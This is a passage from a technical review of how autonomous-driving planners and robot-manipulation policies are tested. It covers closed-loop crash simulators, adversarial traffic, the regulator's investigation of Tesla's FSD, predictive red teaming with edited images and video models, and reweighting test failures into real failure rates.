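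Across eight planners, the rank correlation between this score and the driving score was 0.90. Among the parts, progress had the highest correlation (0.83), followed by staying on the road (0.71) and time to collision (0.59). The collision part had the lowest (0.45).

With eight planners, the rough 95% intervals are 0.5 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90 and −0.4 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.45. These are too wide to establish that the collision part predicts worse than the others. The planners' collision scores also vary little, from 97.8 to 99.5 out of 100, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. Wang and colleagues call this a ceiling effect. A planner that often hit other cars would probably do badly on both benchmarks.

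The L2 error and NAVSIM correlations also come from different groups of planners and different versions of the Bench2Drive rules. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both groups. L2 error ranks these three in exactly the wrong order and NAVSIM ranks them correctly, which agrees with the overall result but adds little evidence.

SafeDrive is the main exception to the match. It has the best collision, road and time-to-collision scores of the eight planners and ranks third on NAVSIM, but only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving. But they also state that the rules used for these eight results report slow driving separately and relax the time limit, which makes this explanation doubtful. Chance may account for part of the difference, since the same planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between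 runs.

The planners also differ in their networks, sensors and training data. Comparing models of one design removes much of this variation. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2025 technical report from Waymo, the robotaxi company, did so with a family of models that shared an architecture. As data and computation grew, open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed power laws of the form

$$\eta(C)=aC^{b}+K$$

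where $C$ is the amount of computation. With a negative $b$, failures fall quickly at first and then level off near $K$. Within that family, a lower open-loop loss went with fewer closed-loop failures, but the relationship broke down between architectures.

Lower open-loop error does not guarantee fewer collisions, even among models that share an architecture. In *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), from the car-parts company Valeo, Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues trained a driving model called VaVAM by imitation alone, in three sizes and with different amounts of data. The smallest model with the least data had an open-loop error of 1.14 metres on nuScenes, compared with 0.80 metres for the largest model with the most data. But in simulated scenes with an oncoming car in the wrong lane, the collision rate was 44.4% for the smallest model and 56.8% for the largest, and one medium-sized model reached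 70.0%. Across their nine models, the rank correlation between open-loop error and collision rate is about −0.88, so the models that copied the human driver best tended to crash most.

Bartoccioni and colleagues suggest that the larger models learned to follow the expert's usual path more rigidly, which fits their finding that these models strayed less from the intended route. In these scenes, however, staying on the usual path leads to a crash. The relationship Waymo reported may hold for ordinary traffic but fail for emergencies that are rare in the recordings.

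### Detecting an obstacle and hitting it

The oncoming-car scenes come from NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, based on European crash-avoidance tests for new cars. It starts from a real nuScenes recording and repeats four steps:

1. A neural renderer, trained on the recording, produces camera images for the car's current position.
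2. The planner uses the images to plan a path.
3. A controller converts the path into steering and acceleration.
4. A simple model of the vehicle moves the car.

Ljungbergh and colleagues edited 14 recordings so that the planner's car would collide with another vehicle after about four seconds if neither changed speed or direction. The other vehicle stands still in the lane, approaches head-on in the wrong lane, or crosses from the side. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes.

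The table gives collision rates for UniAD and VAD with and without a step that adjusts the path to avoid predicted obstacles. The braking rule uses VAD's detections. It keeps the car at a constant speed and brakes if an object appears within two metres to either side of the car's line of travel and less than two seconds ahead.

| Planner | Stationary | Oncoming | From the side |
|---|---|---|---|
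| UniAD | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD with adjustment | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD with adjustment | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |
| VaVAM, largest model | 41.4% | 56.8% | 75.6% |

Without the adjustment, VAD hit a stationary vehicle in 96% of runs, while a crude braking rule using the same detections did so in 6%. VAD's detections therefore contained enough information to stop, but its planned path did not reflect it. The rule fails in head-on scenarios, where braking alone cannot prevent a crash.

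Detection results support the same conclusion. With the stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres away, UniAD located it 97% of the time and VAD 100%. For the oncoming vehicle, the rates were 83% and 96%. The criterion was lenient and counted any detection within two metres of the vehicle's true position. VAD located vehicles crossing from the side only 64% of the time at 15 to 25 metres, partly because its detection range extends only 15 metres to each side. Poor detection could therefore explain some of its side collisions.

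Ljungbergh and colleagues attribute the crashes to the difference between these scenes and the training data. The planners learned from nuScenes, which contains no collisions, so they saw few examples of emergency braking or swerving. VAD's training also penalised paths that conflicted with its own detections, but this did not carry over to the dangerous scenes.

The adjustment step prevents many crashes but causes some. It moves each point on the path separately. In one example, it pushed points to the far side of an obstacle, so the car accelerated into the obstacle.

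Artificial images could also have caused failures, so Ljungbergh and colleagues ran the planners on rendered copies of the original recordings. UniAD's detection score fell from 0.490 to 0.489 and VAD's from 0.449 to 0.413. These drops are small compared with collision rates near 100%. Some conditions remain untested because the renderer cannot show rain or pedestrians properly and the other vehicle never reacts to the planner's car.

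The benchmark can also give a high score to a car that leaves the road. A run without a collision earns 5 points, and a run with one earns up to 4, depending on how much the car has slowed before impact. Bartoccioni and colleagues accidentally trained a faulty model that scored above 4.0 because it left the road and never met the planned hazards. They then added measures of progress and of distance from the intended route. In the oncoming scenes, UniAD got 47.1% of the way to its goal and the VaVAM models 39% to 43%.

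### Traffic chosen to cause a crash

NeuroNCAP uses the same scenarios for every planner. Adversarial traffic tests go further and choose another car's movements to make a particular planner crash.

Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, did this with more than 500 real traffic segments from a Waymo dataset. In the first run of each segment, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths while the test platform recorded how the planner drove. A traffic model then proposed 32 possible paths for one nearby car, and the platform scored each candidate $\tau$:

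$$\mathrm{Score}(\tau)=p\cdot c^{\,w_c}\cdot e^{-w_jJ(\tau)}$$

Here $p$ is the traffic model's probability for the path, $c$ is larger the sooner the path would meet the planner's car, $J$ measures jerky movement, and the two weights set the balance between the terms. The score therefore favours early collisions but discourages movements that real drivers rarely make. The other car followed the highest-scoring path in a second run.

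The share of segments completed fell from 86.7% to 39.8% for UniAD and from 80.6% to 40.8% for VAD. These drops may overstate how badly the planners drive, because Geng and colleagues describe no check that a collision was avoidable, and no driver could avoid a car that swerves across the lane half a metre ahead.

The generated camera images are another weakness of this test. UniAD's average precision in detecting objects was 18.5% on these images, against 37.9% on real ones. Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the traffic rather than image quality, and the planners did complete over 80% of segments in ordinary traffic with the same image generator. But a planner that detects cars poorly may cope in ordinary traffic and fail when it has to respond quickly.

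In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues tested two newer planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, and checked whether escape was possible. A gradient search for the attacking car's movements would normally have to pass through the video generator, which takes far too much computation. They instead built a stand-in for each planner that keeps its planning network but receives the exact positions of road users instead of images. The search adjusted the attacking car's steering and acceleration, within realistic limits, to bring it into the planner's path.

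For each attack, a separate program then looked for a path that kept the planner's car on the road, clear of everyone else and at least 4 metres from the attacker. The car could start to react only after one second. The researchers rejected the 15% of attacks for which the program found no such path. For each planner, they rendered 50 of the remaining scenes as video. SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of the 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26.

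All these collisions were geometrically avoidable, but the program that found the escapes was given the attacker's whole path in advance. A driver has to guess whether a car drifting towards the lane will keep coming, so some of the escapes might be obvious only in hindsight. Asking people to drive the same scenes in a simulator would give a fairer standard.

The other tests differ in how well they establish that a crash was avoidable:

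- In NeuroNCAP, a scene is avoidable if any planner gets through it. After training on 50 generated scenes, SparseDrive scored the full 5 points for stationary obstacles and 4.907 for side collisions. A collision costs at least one point, so it avoided at least 91% of the side collisions. In the oncoming scenes, VaVAM avoided 43% of collisions, though it may sometimes have left the road to do so.
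- In Challenger, a 2025 open-loop test that Seyam and colleagues also used, an attacking car passes close to the recorded route. The test discards any scene that the recorded route cannot pass through safely, so driving as the human did would always avoid a crash.

Challenger increased planners' collision rates by up to 26 times compared with nuScenes, where the rates were tiny. In Seyam and colleagues' tests, DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 0.079% to 1.67%, whereas its closed-loop collision rate on NeuroNCAP was 37.5%.

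Training can improve a planner's results on one kind of test but not the other. After training on scenes similar to Challenger's, DiffusionDrive had a collision rate of 0.63% on Challenger, down from before, but its NeuroNCAP rate was 38.8%, no better than before. Training on Seyam and colleagues' scenes reduced DiffusionDrive's NeuroNCAP rate to 19.2% and SparseDrive's from 28.0% to 12.2%. Training DiffusionDrive on the scenes made for SparseDrive reduced its rate only to 30.8%. Like the image patterns that Kalra and colleagues found, these attacks exploit weaknesses that are partly specific to one network.

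Seyam and colleagues also analysed the original planners' crashes in NeuroNCAP. The planner had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's crashes and 95.8% of SparseDrive's, so better detection would have prevented few of them. They counted a vehicle as detected if the planner located it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. When they raised or lowered that threshold, DiffusionDrive's figure stayed between 89.3% and 97.8%.

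### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four reports of crashes in poor visibility. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, registered as *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, this is the regulator's highest level of investigation, often the last step before a recall, and covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The analysis was still under way on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

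Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. It also added software to detect poor camera visibility so that the car can warn the driver. NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In several cases, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

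The regulator linked nine incidents to the problem, one of them fatal and two with injuries, and was examining six more. According to Tesla's analysis, a later software update might have affected three of the nine if it had been installed.

In NeuroNCAP the planners usually detected the obstacle but failed to avoid it, whereas several of the FSD crashes involved a failure to detect the vehicle ahead. The simulated scenes had reasonably clear views, so they could not show how planners behave when the cameras are nearly blind. Li and colleagues added artificial glare to VAD's images in their open-loop test. The L2 error rose slightly, from 0.37 to 0.44 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.33% to 0.26%. Glare seems harmless in this test because the car's speed was enough to predict the human driver's path.

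NHTSA's investigation covers what FSD detects and when it warns the driver, not how Tesla trained it. The crashes therefore show how a deployed driving system can fail, but they are only indirect evidence about training by imitation.

### What crash counts and mileage measure

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes in July 2026 that involved Tesla's driver assistance, four of them fatal. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more fatal crashes. Both counts come from federal records and include Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, as well as FSD.

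A record number of crashes may reflect more driving, so judging how dangerous a system is requires the miles driven as well as the crash count. If Tesla drivers covered 400 million miles with the system on in July, 236 crashes would be 0.59 per million miles. If they covered 800 million, the rate would be half that.

Small counts are also uncertain. If fatal crashes occur independently, four in a month are compatible with a long-run average of about one to ten a month. The total of 236 is much less uncertain for its size, with a range of roughly 207 to 268.

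Mileage has to come from comparable conditions too. Suppose a system drives 1% of its miles in fog but has 10% of its crashes there. Its crash rate per mile in fog would be about 11 times its rate elsewhere, but the fog crashes would barely raise its overall rate. The public figures do not give Tesla's mileage in glare, fog or dust, so the nine incidents are not enough to calculate a crash rate for those conditions.

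Crash records also combine the system's failures with the driver's ability to correct them. If the system makes $f$ dangerous errors per mile and the driver catches a share $h$ of them, the crash rate is

$$r=f(1-h)$$

Suppose that drivers catch 99% of errors with a timely warning and 95% with a late one. Late warnings would then lead to five times as many crashes for the same number of planner errors. In a simulator without a human driver, the share of errors the driver catches, $h$, is zero, so a test measures the planner's own errors. Crash counts for the supervised system also reflect the driver's help, which matters in deciding whether that system is safe enough to use.

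Crash records can also be incomplete. NHTSA (2026) draws on media reports and on crashes that manufacturers must report. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. Redactions in the public records make it hard for outsiders to check what happened. The crashes also involve different software versions, whereas a simulator can run the same scene 100 times on each version to test whether an update helped.

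An advantage of real driving over simulated tests is that situations occur at their natural frequency. NeuroNCAP's 37.5% collision rate applies to scenes that the researchers set up to end in a crash. Turning a test result into a crash rate requires weighting it by how often such situations occur, and Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that dangerous interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time.

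### Patches on the road surface

A planner can also have a weakness that appears in no crash record because nobody has exploited it on a public road. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) looked for such a weakness in the lane-centring function of openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system. They searched for patterns that look like dirt on the road but mislead the lane-detection network, so that the car steers out of its lane.

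The search for effective patches had to account for how steering changes the car's view of the patch. In 80 scenarios from recorded drives, the patches succeeded more than 97.5% of the time. They took less than a second on average, which is faster than a typical driver reacts, so human supervision would offer little protection. In a driving simulator, the attack caused a collision in every scenario tested, even with automatic emergency braking. For the test on a real car, the researchers fed recorded attack data into its software instead of driving over a patch.

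Sato and colleagues treat the target as a lane-detection model, so their result, like the FSD crashes, is only indirect evidence about imitation. The risk also differs from that of fog, which occurs naturally, because a car meets one of these patches only if somebody makes it and lays it on the road. Past mileage gives no estimate of how often that will happen.

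## Predicting real-robot failures before the robot runs

Testing a robot arm requires a person to arrange each scene and put the objects back after every attempt. Testing one policy under twelve changed conditions, with 20 rollouts for each, takes 240 rollouts, and the results become much less useful once engineers retrain the policy. Several groups have therefore tried to use pictures of a changed scene to predict how well a robot will do in it.

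In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used a method called RoboART to predict real-robot failures before running the robot. Red teaming means searching for a system's weaknesses before an opponent or an accident exposes them.

### Edited images and a threshold

RoboART starts from ordinary camera images taken at the first moment of a rollout. For each changed condition it goes through four steps:

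1. An image editor alters the images according to a written instruction, such as adding a trash can at the edge of the mat. It makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.
2. The policy's network converts each edited image into its internal representation, the list of numbers from which it computes the actions.
3. A program measures how far this representation lies from the representations of training images.
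4. The program flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. The share of flagged images is the predicted failure rate.

The distance is an average over the $k$ training images $o_1,\dots,o_k$ whose representations are closest to that of the edited image $o$. With $\phi$ for the representation,

$$s(o)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o_i)\rVert}\right)$$

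Suppose the representation had only two numbers, and the two closest training images were at (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28). An edited image at (0.8, 0.6) has cosine distances of 0.2 and 0.064 from them, so its score is the average, 0.132. Real representations are much longer, and the two policies that Majumdar and colleagues tested use 512 numbers and more than 260,000.

The threshold depends on the policy's success rate $R$ under nominal conditions, which has to be measured on the real robot. It is the $\lceil (n+1)R\rceil$-th smallest score among $n$ ordinary images kept out of training. With $R=0.65$ and 99 images, this is the 65th-smallest score, which leaves 34 of the 99 images above the threshold, close to the 35% of rollouts that fail. If 88 of 100 images edited to show a different table height score above this threshold, the predicted success rate at that height is 12%. If 38 of 100 images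 edited to show a person nearby score above it, the predicted rate is 62%.

This procedure makes two rates agree under nominal conditions, but it does not check whether the robot fails on the flagged images. The prediction for a changed condition therefore depends on unfamiliar images and failures increasing together.

### Twelve conditions on a real arm

Majumdar and colleagues tested the assumption on an arm, using two policies they had trained to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations. A motion planner generated all the demonstrations automatically, with fixed lighting and a pink background. One policy was an ordinary diffusion policy, and the other was a hybrid that chooses between predicting a detailed movement and predicting a single target position for a planner to reach. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 nominal rollouts.

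The twelve conditions were red, green or blue light, a red, green or blue table background, one of four distracting objects, a person close to the table, and a different table height. The team ran each policy at least 20 times in each condition, for more than 500 rollouts.

Intuition is a poor guide to which of these changes matter. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a stranger in the picture made little difference. One might have expected the opposite, because the demonstrations varied the objects' positions on the table. RoboART correctly predicted that the change in height would do far more damage than the person.

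The table compares predicted and measured success rates across the twelve conditions. To test the distance measure by itself, Majumdar and colleagues also ran it on real photographs from the changed scenes.

| Policy | Images | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Edited, 100 per condition | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Hybrid | Real, about 20 per condition | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Diffusion | Edited, 100 per condition | 0.7 | 0.19 |
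| Diffusion | Real, about 20 per condition | 0.8 | 0.21 |

An error of 0.10 is about as low as this experiment could measure. With 20 rollouts per condition, the measured success rates are off by up to about 0.09 on average, so even perfect predictions would appear to have an error of that size. Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 0.19, about twice as large, as roughly within the noise of 20 trials, which is generous for an average over twelve conditions.

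Some of the accuracy may also come from choices made when the real results were already available. The result depends on $k$ and on the number of training images used for comparison, and these settings differ between the two policies. The hybrid policy's error ranges from 0.10 to 0.23 across the settings in the paper's appendix, and the headline figure is the lowest. For the diffusion policy on real photographs, the standard threshold flagged most images in the changed scenes, so the team recalculated it as if nominal success were 80% instead of 65%. An engineer with no real results from the changed conditions would not know which settings to pick or when to correct the threshold.

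RoboART's ranking of conditions is more useful than its exact rates. An engineer who can test only three conditions on the robot would do well to start with the three it ranks worst.

### Collecting data for the worst conditions

The ranking can also guide data collection. For the hybrid policy, RoboART predicted the lowest success under blue light, with a blue background and at the changed table height. For each of these conditions, Majumdar and colleagues spent roughly an hour recording about 100 new demonstrations. They then continued training the policy on a mixture of 80% old and 20% new data.

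Success in the three conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. It also rose by a factor of two to five under red and green light and on red and green backgrounds, although the collected data included none of these. Success under nominal conditions improved as well. By contrast, when Fei and colleagues retrained a model on altered LIBERO demonstrations, it hardly improved at new starting poses, because they had replayed old movements in new scenes. Here the planner recorded new movements at the new table height, so the data contained the correct reach.

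Large multiples are easier to reach from a low success rate, since a policy that succeeds 10% of the time can improve sevenfold and still fail in three rollouts out of ten. The experiment also lacks a comparison with 300 demonstrations from randomly picked conditions, so it shows that varied new data helped, but not how much of the gain came from choosing the right conditions. The conditions without new data differed from the blue ones only in colour, so they give little evidence about whether the benefit would extend to other changes, such as a new camera position.

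### Rolling a policy forward in a video model

RoboART predicts the outcome of a rollout from its first image, so it cannot detect a mistake that develops halfway through, as a video model in principle can. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues fine-tuned Google's video generator Veo on robot recordings to take the current camera images and a planned sequence of arm positions and generate the images that would follow. The policy plans its next movement from the generated images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot completed the task.

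The researchers tested eight versions of a vision-language-action policy on a two-armed robot, with more than 1,600 real rollouts across five tasks. For changed conditions, they used an image editor to alter the overhead camera's picture and a second version of Veo to generate matching views for the other three cameras. They then recreated the edited scenes in the real world as closely as they could.

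The experiment compared four changes for the policy that did best under nominal conditions: a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy as a distractor, a large soft toy as a distractor, and a new object to pick up. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The video model correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the new object most.

However, the correlation rests on only four points. If the predictions were unrelated to the real results, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur about 14% of the time. The video model's success rates were also lower than the real ones, both here and under nominal conditions, so an engineer could not tell from them whether the policy succeeds often enough to use.

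The videos also show how a policy fails. A robot told to put a pink brush in a bowl went for a banana, a more familiar object, much as the arms in LIBERO fetched their usual object. Choromanski and colleagues used the same approach to look for dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. In one generated scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was near the block, and its gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

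### Missed grasps that become lifts

Other video models err in the opposite direction to Veo. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two video models with real rollouts on three tasks, and both made the tasks easier than they were in reality. A common cause is that the models learn mainly from successful demonstrations, in which the object nearly always rises after the gripper closes. When a policy closes the gripper beside the object, the video may show the object rising anyway.

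*ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) added failed attempts from a physics simulator to the video model's training data, then compared success rates in the model with real ones for three policies on four tasks. Without the failures, the fitted line between real success $x$ and predicted success $y$, in percent, was $y=0.76x+18.4$, and with them it was $y=0.82x+10.5$. On these lines, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would have a predicted rate of about 26% without the failure data and about 19% with it. The correlation was high in both cases, at 0.93 without the failures and 0.95 with them, so a high correlation does not rule out large errors for the policies that fail most.

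Correlations also depend heavily on which policies are compared. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) used a video model to score policies from RoboArena, a project in which many laboratories test the same general-purpose robot policies. For six policies with real task-progress scores between 0.35 and 0.46, the correlation between the video model's scores and the real ones was 0.05. Adding a seventh policy with a real score of 0.05 made the overall correlation high, because the video model scored this policy, which hardly worked, below the others. On two narrower tasks, the correlation was 0.89 for folding a towel and 0.18 for putting a carrot in a bowl.

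*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies from the same project. But its video model received the actions each policy had produced in the matching real session, so the result tests whether the model generates the right consequences of known actions. Predicting a failure before the robot runs requires the policy to choose its actions from generated images, and errors in those images can change what it does.

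Judging the videos introduces further errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a vision-language model as the judge, which sometimes rated videos as successes or near successes when the scene had hardly changed. In other videos the object fell apart or changed shape once the gripper touched it.

A few real trials can correct a video model's average error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated rollouts with a small number of scenes tried both ways. If $f(X)$ is the simulated result for scene $X$ and $Y$ the real one, the basic form of the estimate is

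$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(X_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big)$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 40% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 scenes tried both ways, it succeeds in 45% of the simulated rollouts and 60% of the real ones. Adding this 15-point difference to the 40% gives an estimated real success rate of 55%. The correction holds only for the policy and the mixture of scenes in the paired trials. As Gao and colleagues point out in their survey of robot learning, an updated policy may reach states that the earlier comparison never covered, so engineers have to check the predictor again even if they have not changed it.

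Badithela and colleagues used predictions to decide which policies to test first on the robot, in a procedure that limits the risk of a wrong ranking however good or bad the predictions are. For the towel task, where the predictions were good, the full ranking took 195 real rollouts instead of 204. For the carrot task, where they were poor, it took slightly more rollouts than using no predictions.

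### Blind trials on real robots

Measuring failure rates under changed conditions still requires running the robot, and the people involved can bias the results. An operator who knows that the next policy is the new one may place the cup a little more conveniently or wait a little longer before calling a failure. The Toyota Research Institute team guarded against this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), where "large behavior model" means a policy pretrained on many tasks.

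The operators did not know which policy was running. For each starting scene, they ran every policy once, in random order, so that changes in daylight would affect all the policies about equally. Before each rollout, they moved the objects until the live camera image matched a stored image of the intended scene. A separate group re-scored about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts and found a 2.3% discrepancy in the success results. In total, the paper reports 1,800 real rollouts and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

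The team changed the real conditions either by moving a task to a robot station that had supplied none of the demonstrations used to fine-tune the policy for that task, or by replacing the objects with new ones and adding clutter. Across all tasks combined, the pretrained and fine-tuned policies beat policies trained from scratch under both kinds of change, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of the five individual comparisons. With 50 rollouts per policy, two success rates near 50% must differ by about 20 percentage points or more before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

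The team's physics simulator predicted these results inconsistently. For two tasks, moving a kiwi and turning a mug the right way up, every policy did better on the real robot than in simulation. For the mug, this may be partly because the simulator stopped each rollout after a fixed time, while the human operators let the robot finish. Badithela and colleagues calculated the correlation between simulated and real scores in six sets of results from this study and got values from −0.55 to 0.997. Each set contains only three policies, so chance variation in one policy's score can move the correlation from one end of that range to the other.

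One simulated task also contradicts the assumption behind RoboART that policies fail more often as images become less familiar. When the fine-tuned policy had to turn a cup upside down under nominal conditions, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 rollouts. With changed lighting, textures and camera positions, this failure disappeared.

### Changes that no edited image contains

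RoboART's predictions depend only on camera images, so filling an opaque bottle with sand doesn't change them, although the gripper may now drop the bottle. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest physics simulation for such cases. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses simulation to search for small deformations of objects that make a grasping program or an insertion policy fail, and the deformed shapes also caused failures on real hardware. Unlike image editing, this search covers contact, but it needs a simulator that models contact well.

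Even visible changes can be rendered incorrectly. Edits that changed the colour of the light left the objects' shadows unchanged. The editor also altered the overhead and wrist images separately, so a new object's shape and position were inconsistent between the two views. RoboART imitated a change in table height by enlarging part of the image. Veo sometimes made an object appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling a different one, and Choromanski and colleagues list contact with small objects as a remaining weakness.

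RoboART also measures distance in the policy's own representation, which can hide a failure. Zhou and colleagues found that an arm still closed its gripper where the salad dressing bottle usually stood after they had removed it. If a policy largely ignores the bottle, moving it may hardly change the policy's representation. RoboART would then flag few images and predict success, even though the policy reaches for empty space.

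All these methods begin with a list of changes that a person wrote. Majumdar and colleagues chose factors that commonly cause trouble for policies trained by behaviour cloning. The Toyota team informally tried earlier models under many conditions and kept the changes that were easy to set up. It left out those that made most rollouts fail, because they would not have helped it compare policies. This is sensible for ranking policies, but it omits the conditions that matter most to someone deciding where a robot may work. Majumdar and colleagues propose extending the list in rounds, each trying variations on whatever scored badly in the last. Such a search could get from blue light to purple light, but it would probably miss unrelated changes such as a worn gripper pad.

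## From failures found to a failure rate

Researchers often conclude that a policy does not generalise because it fails on a test input $x$ where the right action seems obvious. This reasoning is sound in some cases, depending on whether the right action really is clear, whether $x$ can occur in use, and how often it does.

### From one failure to a verdict

In some failed tests, such as those with the cat and dog pictures, the policy had no right action to take. Newer benchmarks check for this problem. *LIBERO-RIG*, which alters the hardware of a simulated arm, verifies that each altered condition can be solved by either one of the tested models or a controller that knows exactly what has changed. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) used human review of 19,776 rollouts to correct or remove any of its 1,648 altered tasks that made no sense or that no arm could do. These checks establish that a right action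 exists, but not always that the policy had enough information to find it. For example, a controller may know that the camera is misaligned by 10 degrees when the policy does not.

Tiny pixel changes meet the requirement of a clear right action, because the can is still where it was. It is less clear whether they can occur in use, since an optimised pattern reaches the policy only if somebody inserts it into the software or prints it on an object. Inputs that are absent from the training data can still occur in use. For example, a chess position with three white queens had zero probability in the filtered training data of Mészáros and colleagues, but players do reach such positions.

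The conclusion also depends on what "generalise" means. One failure within a budget $\varepsilon$ disproves generalisation if the word means that no change within that budget causes a failure. If it means that the policy rarely fails in use, one failure shows only that the failure rate is above zero, and only if the input can occur in use. A policy may rely on the fragile cues that Ilyas and colleagues described and still succeed on nearly every ordinary image.

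### Recovering a rate by reweighting

Suppose that a car meets glare in 1% of its drives. Its driving policy fails in 1% of drives without glare and in 50% of drives with it. The overall failure rate is

$$0.99\times1\%+0.01\times50\%=1.49\%$$

A tester who wants to study glare might include it in half of the test drives. The policy then fails in 25.5% of all the test drives, about 17 times the true rate. The tester can correct for this, because they know how much the test over-represents glare. Drives without glare make up 99% of use but 50% of the test, so each counts $0.99/0.5=1.98$ times. Drives with glare each count $0.01/0.5=0.02$ times. In 1,000 test drives, the tester would expect 5 failures without glare and 250 with it, so the corrected rate is $(5\times1.98+250\times0.02)/1000$, which equals the true rate of 1.49%.

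This method is called importance weighting. Let $U$ be the distribution of situations in use and $Q$ the distribution that the tester samples. With $F(\pi,x)=1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim U}\big[F(\pi,x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{U(x)}{Q(x)}\,F(\pi,x)\right]$$

The tester has to know the weight $U(x)/Q(x)$. For glare, driving records can supply a reasonable estimate, but the failure rate is sensitive to it. The rate is 3.45% if glare occurs in 5% of drives and 1.05% if it occurs in 0.1%. The test drives also have to contain typical glare. If the tester picks the worst sun angle for every drive, they will measure the failure rate for that angle, and the weight of 0.02 does not correct for this.

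No such records exist for an optimised pixel pattern. Camera noise could in principle produce the pattern, so its probability may not be exactly zero, but nobody can calculate it. If the probability is zero, the weight is also zero, and failures on the pattern add nothing to the rate, however many the tester finds. Missing conditions that do occur is more dangerous. If the tester never samples glare, $Q$ is zero there, and no weight can recover the missing failures. The estimate in the example would be 0.99%, with no sign that a third of all failures were missing.

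If the exact frequency of a situation is unknown, an upper limit is sometimes enough. A situation that occurs in at most one drive in 10,000 adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate, even if the policy always fails in it. We cannot get such a limit from past records for deliberate attacks such as the road patches.

### Adversarial examples with known weights

Weights can be calculated for some adversarial examples if the search uses only changes whose probability the tester can work out. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) used such weights to examine image classifiers. Researchers had chosen models for years by their scores on the same test images, so those scores might overstate the models' accuracy on new images. A fresh test set from the same distribution would show whether they do, but one is rarely available.

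Their method takes each image that the classifier gets right and looks for a shift of up to five pixels that makes it wrong. It needs three conditions:

- The shift does not change the correct label.
- The shifted image is as probable as the original.
- Images that the classifier already gets wrong stay as they are, so that the search still covers every error that would occur without it.

The weight of a misclassified image is then $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of neighbouring images that the search would move onto it. Suppose there are only three possible images, all equally likely, and the classifier gets only the middle one wrong. Its true error rate is one third. The search moves the two outer images onto the middle one, so all three samples are errors, but each has a weight of one third, and the estimate, which is the average of these weights, is also one third.

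The estimate therefore measures the ordinary error rate, not the error rate under attack. It is informative when the classifier has adapted to the test images. If the test set contained only the two outer images and the classifier had memorised them, the ordinary test error would be zero, but the weighted estimate would be one third. In a large sample, a gap like that is evidence that the classifier and the test set are not independent.

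Werpachowski and colleagues first tried the method on a case where they knew the network had overfitted. On all 1,271,167 training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it detected overfitting in the network VGG16 with 99.9994% confidence. On the test set it detected no overfitting in VGG16 ($p=0.96$), or in another network, ResNet-50, even after they had trained it 120 times. They acknowledge that the method may be too weak, because it missed the overfitting that was certainly there when they ran it on samples of the training set about as large as the test set.

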